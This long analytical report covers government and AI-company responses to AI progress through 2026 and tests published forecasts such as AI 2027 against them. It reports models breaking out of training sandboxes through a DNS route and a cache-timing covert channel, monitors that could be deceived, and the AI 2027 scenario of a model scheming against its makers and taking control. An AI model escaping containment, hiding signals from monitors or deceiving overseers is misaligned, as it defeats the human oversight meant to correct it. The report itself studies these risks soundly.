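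Under the US AI accord, companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. They also agreed to keep their models from breaking into other people's computers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord leaves the choice of auditor and testing method open. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

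Officials added a timetable in December. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and their board committees will aim to meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In October Trump also set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter includes considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its first purpose, however, is to keep the United States ahead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator,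 welcomed the appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

### How the two forecasts stand

Barnett's forecast was about the United States, where no rule yet requires what it described. California's law comes closest, but it lets companies decide whether and how to look for deception. The accord's promise to monitor alignment is voluntary. In Europe, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks, and an official code of practice lists loss of control among those risks.

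His deadline is still eight years away. If the chance of such a rule were the same every year, three years without one would lower his 60% to about 49% and his 90% to about 81%:

1 − 0.4^(8/11) ≈ 0.49 and 1 − 0.1^(8/11) ≈ 0.81.

The chance will probably change over time. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Americans will elect a president twice before 2035. Blair Levin, a former telecoms official, said on a Broadband Breakfast panel that he thought Democrats would refuse to pass a bill that broadly overrides state laws, and that Trump would be unlikely to sign one that leaves them alone. Another panellist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought a deal was possible that overrides the states only on safety testing, the subject of Barnett's forecast. The lower half of Barnett's range still looks reasonable.

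Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as AI improved has been less accurate at the federal level. The federal government required reporting in 2023, when models were much weaker, but now relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

Aschenbrenner has so far been right about which officials would become involved and wrong about a government takeover. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard from May 2026, found that most of his technology forecasts were on track but most of the political steps he called for had not happened. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and chip export controls had loosened. Since then, the Commerce Department has restricted two models for 18 days, and the intelligence chief has taken charge of AI policy. Senior officials have reportedly discussed buying stakes in AI companies. The NSA reportedly uses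 Mythos for offensive operations, possibly with help from Anthropic staff. But private companies still decide what to train, and the accord leaves them to police themselves.

The comparison with March 2020 also fails so far in how restrictions ended. Lockdowns lasted until infections fell, but the Fable directive ended after negotiations, even as models kept becoming more capable.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project has up to two years left to come true, and it may help bring that project about. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his essay with making the idea mainstream. Within months of the essay's publication, a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. If Congress funds one, it will be hard to tell how much his forecast influenced the decision.

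### Governments that speed AI up

Much of what governments have done in response to AI progress is meant to produce more of it. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). When the plan appeared in July, he signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes. Biden's order was also a response to AI progress, but his officials wanted to know more about the dangers of powerful models, while Trump's wanted to build them before China did.

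China has both restrained AI and promoted it. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that generates text and images. The final rules, issued in July, require companies that offer such services to the public to keep out content the state forbids. They exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so they do not cover the stage at which a dangerous model would first exist. In August 2025 the government launched a plan, "AI Plus", to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70% of its target market by 2027. By June 2026 China had also extended its trade secret protections to data and algorithms, to stop technology from leaking abroad. This could slow foreign rivals but does not make Chinese models safer.

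The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. The technical standards companies needed were late, and companies and governments worried about Europe's competitiveness. Legislators then agreed to delay the high-risk rules.

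The delay matters less for catastrophic risk, because the rules for the most powerful models had already taken effect in August 2025. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, to help enforce the Act. The same week it published a plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity.

Chip export policy is harder to classify, because a government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival slows the rival's AI, but usually to keep its own companies ahead. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026, but that none had yet shipped.

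The policy began to tighten again in November, after reports that US officials suspected a former executive of a large Nvidia customer of working for Chinese intelligence. Within weeks, fear of China led the department to move to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, while the bill on safety audits remained unfinished.

### Data centres and campaign money

State governments have restricted data centres more readily than AI models. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze new data centre connections to the power grid. Connection requests had reached more than five times the grid's record demand, though this overstates what developers would have built, because they often file requests for several sites and build on only one. Abbott had earlier welcomed data centres and was three months from an election. His decision followed the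 AI industry's rapid growth, but it concerned electricity rather than anything an AI model had done.

In the same year, New York's legislature passed a bill to halt new data centres for one year, and the governor of Illinois suspended tax breaks for them. But according to Transformer, labour unions, whose members build data centres, helped to defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania.

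AI companies and investors tried to influence Congress through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports safety rules.

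Such spending has limits. Both groups planned to support Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, so no one could tell from his success which policy the donations had bought. Leading the Future also embarrassed its allies when it turned out to be behind several fake social media accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist who posted violent rhetoric. The group's non-profit arm called them parody accounts run by a contractor, and OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. In California, Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's AI safety law, finished first in his congressional primary.

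The money also failed to keep AI's harms out of the November campaign. Candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Their election does not guarantee a safety law. Levin predicted that an AI market bubble would burst and that whichever party had just regulated the industry would be blamed for people's losses. He expected both parties to show concern while trying to avoid responsibility. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

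Campaign spending may also matter less than personal access to the president. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks stopped the May order in a single night, at least for a while.

### Going to court

People who cannot persuade a legislature to act can go to court instead. Transformer reported that by early June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company knowingly caused harm as it raced to win.

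A suit that asked a court to halt the development of more powerful models would probably be harder to win. Courts generally expect plaintiffs to show that they have suffered harm or soon will, which is difficult when the main harm is uncertain and in the future. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry that the president is promoting. The plaintiffs could, however, quote the companies' own warnings. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that has told investors this would find it awkward to deny the danger in court.

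A narrower change in the law might influence companies more. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, so that people they injure could sue under product liability law. That would give companies a reason to prevent accidents whose victims could sue, but it would do little about a catastrophe that left no working courts.

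### Whether it is enough to react

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should mostly respond to problems as they appear. In an essay about jobs that Transformer quotes, he and Anton Leicht advised governments to stop hindering people's experiments with AI and to watch closely enough to change course if necessary. They also observed that policymakers who ask "what will happen" often forget that their own decisions will help determine the answer. Forecasters make the same mistake when they assume that society won't respond to AI progress.

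There is a good case for waiting until a problem appears before regulating, because officials who write rules years ahead have to guess which dangers will matter. The Fable directive shows that they can misjudge even a present danger. But a government that waits has to notice the problem and act within the lead time. Past responses give a rough idea of how long this takes.

| Event | Government measure | Time between them | Binding on companies? |
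|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI, July 2023 | 8 months | Yes |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Biden's order, October 2023 | 11 months | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | Trump's order, June 2026 | About 2 months | No |
| Bypass of Fable's safeguards, June 2026 | Export directive, June 2026 | Days | Yes, for 18 days |
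| OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, July 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 | About 10 weeks | No |

The US government reacted faster in 2026 than in 2023, but the faster measures were either voluntary or short-lived. Each came from the president or a department acting alone. Congress, which can make lasting national rules, had still not passed a law on frontier model safety four years after ChatGPT's release.

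The table also measures each response time from when outsiders learned of the event. Mythos had already been in internal use for a month before the government knew, so a government relying on Ball's approach would need some way to find out what is happening inside the companies. Early access to models would help, yet Ball called the June order a mistake. He thought it prepared the way for a licensing system, and he objected that the administration was classifying the details of how the voluntary scheme would work. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department was deciding by private letter who could use Fable.

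## How AI companies have restrained themselves

An AI company learns what its newest model can do before any government does, and it can stop a training run without waiting for a law. It also has selfish reasons to be careful. An accident can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and a company that polices itself may persuade legislators that a strict law is unnecessary.

By autumn 2026, AI models had caused real accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists several besides the attack on Hugging Face. Meta's Muse model broke into another company after a configuration mistake during a security test let it reach the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fear for its reputation can lead a company to keep quiet about accidents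 as well as to prevent them.

Companies also need to keep their researchers, who can easily find work at a rival. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July argued that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports OpenAI's response that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Critics often dismiss such statements as advertising, or as an attempt to write rules that keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answered that he had signed because he agreed with the letter, and that everyone he knew who signed it was sincere. This is good evidence that the staff are sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives who decide what to train.

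Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks recruitment can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says the companies usually then become much more interested in those practices, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

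Competition is the main reason not to slow down. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that stops work for a few months could therefore lose its lead.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that names dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes two of the policy's levels. A model at level 2 can give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than those a web search would find. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect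 it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a short delay that Amodei called painful.

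The policy had also committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not make a more dangerous model safe. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. A company in the assurance game reasons the same way when it keeps going because it expects the others to.

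Anthropic held back more in the ten months after it removed the promise than it had while the promise was in force. Its models had become more dangerous, which probably influenced its conduct more than the wording of its policy did. Forecasters would have been wrong to treat the promise as binding, and also wrong to take its removal as a sign that Anthropic would never slow down.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

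Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up more through restraint than any other AI company is known to have done, and it did so without any agreement from its rivals.

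Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it. It gives much less protection against the model itself, because the company's staff can go on using it, including to build the next one. Withholding models may also slow foreign competitors, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models after their release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

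### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some training, as well as release. On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model that was supposed to have no internet access contacted an outside chatbot. It exploited a configuration error to send messages through the system that looks up internet addresses. A model that OpenAI used to monitor the training detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September.

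After July, OpenAI cut many of its training systems' connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026) reports that when the company set AI agents to attack these remaining services, the agents found flaws in almost all of them, and that these flaws gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI then resumed training with no live internet access because of these findings, and its models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) adds that the attacking agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a way to signal to each other by changing how long data in a processor's memory cache took to load. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and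 added checks for models that try to collaborate.

In November it introduced a central stop system called Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses the request, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

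A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) acknowledges that these arguments are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

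The September pause lasted only 11 days, but the changes stayed in place after it ended. These changes still depend on noticing problems. Control Room can stop a job quickly once a monitor has raised the alarm, but it does not help if a model has deceived the monitor.

### Why outsiders doubted Anthropic

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version,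 METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Low risk of this kind lasts only as long as the models stay limited. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the year as it used to make in 92 weeks:

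2 × (52 − 6) = 92.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision on pauses. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People with such different aims may agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings but disagree about what it should do instead.

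Amodei addressed the charge of racing in his essay 12 days later. He wrote that the Race to the Top did not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI, and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger thezvi replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed it could, or how the company would find out if it was wrong.

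### Six weeks, and what they delay

The same essay announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

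Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, is moving well over 100 more, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller-scale research continues. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

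A six-week delay is long for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but it postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. He thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the model they start training in January can include improvements they would not have had in November.

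The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic keeps it throughout takeoff, because it applies to each new model and so slows work on the next. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how both waits would affect when superintelligence arrives. Lifland had already estimated their effect on two milestones that come before superintelligence.

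| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they support each other less than they seem to. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that companies should pause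 AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China.

Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi reports that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

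Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Amodei spoke of "costly delays". Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the stock at the same time, so the rise does not prove that shareholders liked the delay, but it suggests that they did not expect it to cost the company much.

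### Limits for everyone

A company acting alone can delay dangerous AI only until the next company builds it. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 15 months. If only the first pauses for six months, the second gets there in month 14, so the capability arrives just two months later and the first company falls to last place. If all three pause for six months, the capability arrives six months later and the companies stay in the same order.

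OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

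Companies would need a shared measure of capability to know when they had reached a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, along with other tests. If p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity.

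Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the main measure, but it doesn't weaken the case for shared limits.

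Governments could obstruct an agreement even if the companies found a good measure. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported his call for pacing that month, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026). The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

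### Forecasts in which no company slows down

A forecast that ignores society's response to AI progress assumes that every company will train its next model as fast as it can. By December 2026, the two leading companies had both held back from doing so.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Less than a week of tests |
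| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About 4 months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

A forecaster who assumed that no company would ever slow down was therefore wrong, but the mistake has so far had little effect on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Those forecasts are usually uncertain by years, and nothing in the table is likely to have shifted AGI's arrival by more than a few weeks.

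The mistake could matter more for forecasts of risk. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may reduce the chance of a catastrophe even if it barely delays AGI, and so may training models without internet access. A forecaster who counted only the delay of 2 to 3 days would leave out these effects, which nobody has estimated as carefully as the AI Futures Project estimated the delay.

How much the companies restrain themselves also depends on how alarmed they are. OpenAI paused after its models misbehaved. Anthropic had no incident of its own when it delayed pretraining, but Amodei's call for pacing in September cited the attack on Hugging Face. If the next models are more alarming, longer pauses are plausible. Shorter pauses, or none, are also plausible, because those models would be worth more to whichever company kept going, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause because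 its rivals had not made the same promise.

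## What published AI forecasts assume about society's response

The companies' delays in 2026 were too short to invalidate most AGI forecasts, but longer delays, new laws and larger protests may follow. Some forecasters write scenarios that include a government and a public. Others assign regulation its own probability or exclude it in a parenthetical remark.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models gradually take over its research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes as well as its best engineers, and faster. By August its AI can do all AI research, and by December it has a superintelligence.

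People in the story react long before then. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. OpenBrain withholds a model called Agent-2 from the public because it is dangerous, much as Anthropic later did with Mythos. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the President orders cyberattacks in response. The White House tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, and offers voters job training and unemployment insurance. Rival companies ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

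None of this slows OpenBrain's research much. The reaction that could slow it begins in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that a newer model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 20% of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. The AI Futures Project has defended 4% as its Gallup forecast for 2027, but that figure presumably describes the public before such a leak. Officials join OpenBrain's executives on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4.

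The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests and wins the trust of senior officials. China offers large concessions for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. People probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

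In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. But the President also closes the AGI projects of five rival American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The response makes the AI safer but gives far more power to a small group, some of whom think about seizing control.

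*AI 2027* treats society's response as decisive rather than fixed, since two committee members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other. It does assume that Congress and the courts do almost nothing, on the grounds that both would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Congress has so far failed to pass a law on frontier AI safety, which supports this assumption.

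The scenario's weakest social assumption is that nothing alarming happens in public before the leak. In the story, earlier fears about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes have not come true, so people dismiss later warnings. In reality, the attack on Hugging Face came 15 months before the date of the fictional leak, and both leading companies had held back some training by the end of 2026. The public has therefore had more time to become alarmed than it does in the story.

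Society also has very little time to respond, since less than three months pass between the leak and the end of December 2027. The White House's accord after the Hugging Face attack took about ten weeks. At that speed, the government in the story would finish a similar document just as people were losing control.

A slower takeoff would give society somewhat more time to respond. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify, and they later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, three months of the scenario would take about four and a half months.

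The authors did not present this exact course of events as likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Eli Lifland, another author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that even the story's account of the AI's goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The same caution applies to the leak and the votes, which illustrate how a response might work but not how probable one is.

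The authors did not recommend the slowdown ending either. In July 2026 they published their recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan describes what governments should do, so its title is not a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2040.

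*AI 2027* has also become part of the response it was meant to predict. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* recounts that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario but did not know whether the United States could pause. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If officials slow AI down partly because of the scenario, its dates will be wrong, which would be a success by its authors' standards.

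### Buterin's objection

Most critics of *AI 2027* thought its timelines were too short. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected instead that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is. The scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argued that a civilisation with that kind of medicine should be hard to wipe out with a dozen engineered diseases in 2030.

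He worked through the attack in some detail. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by half as much again. If these effects are independent, they multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so measles could no longer spread. Buterin estimated the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end measles would still spread, though far more slowly. An AI could also design something worse than measles. Buterin conceded that these measures would not stop tiny killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing immune systems might not recognise.

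Buterin argued that the defence did not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of failing even partly. He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it, he suggested, and people could have a personal AI that warned them when another AI was manipulating them. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected partners is a real example of the defence against hacking.

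Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong the next day, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and answered it in the comments. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, by the pseudonymous writer Shanzson, Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline would allow more defensive technology and challenged Buterin to write his own scenario.

A stronger reply is that defences do improve in the scenario, but the AI designs and runs them. By 2029 the American and Chinese militaries have swarms of drones and new missile interceptors, all built on their AIs' advice. Buterin expected the world's second-strongest AI to help protect people from the strongest, but in the scenario the second-strongest is a Chinese AI that is also misaligned, and it secretly makes a deal with Agent-5 at humanity's expense. A personal AI guardian would not help either, because nobody in that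 ending knows how to make one loyal.

Buterin recognised part of this problem when he wrote that his defences require local authorities that are not all controlled by the leading AI, systems it cannot hack all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. People stayed at home in March 2020 because they could see others dying, but in the story life keeps improving until the attack. Someone would have to fit millions of buildings with lamps and sensors to guard against a danger that most people no longer believed in.

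Better defences may also deter an AI less than Buterin hoped. Agent-5 cares more about being sure of success than about speed, and it avoids open revolt in 2027 because people could still switch it off. An AI like that might respond to better defences by waiting. The delay would still be valuable if people used it to find out what the AI wanted.

Buterin's objection works better against the bioweapon attack of 2030 than against the loss of control in December 2027, because most of the technology he describes does not yet exist at that point. The objection matters more if takeoff is slower or if several AIs with different aims keep each other in check. Buterin's own timelines were longer, and he accepted that his arguments became stronger as timelines lengthened. He also favoured slowing AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

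### The condition in the November 2026 timelines

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

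Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Their earlier models had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%.

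They then extended several trends. One was AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing conclusions from them. A straight line through recent progress in research taste reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027. Extending companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. The group's fuller model, which includes AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure.

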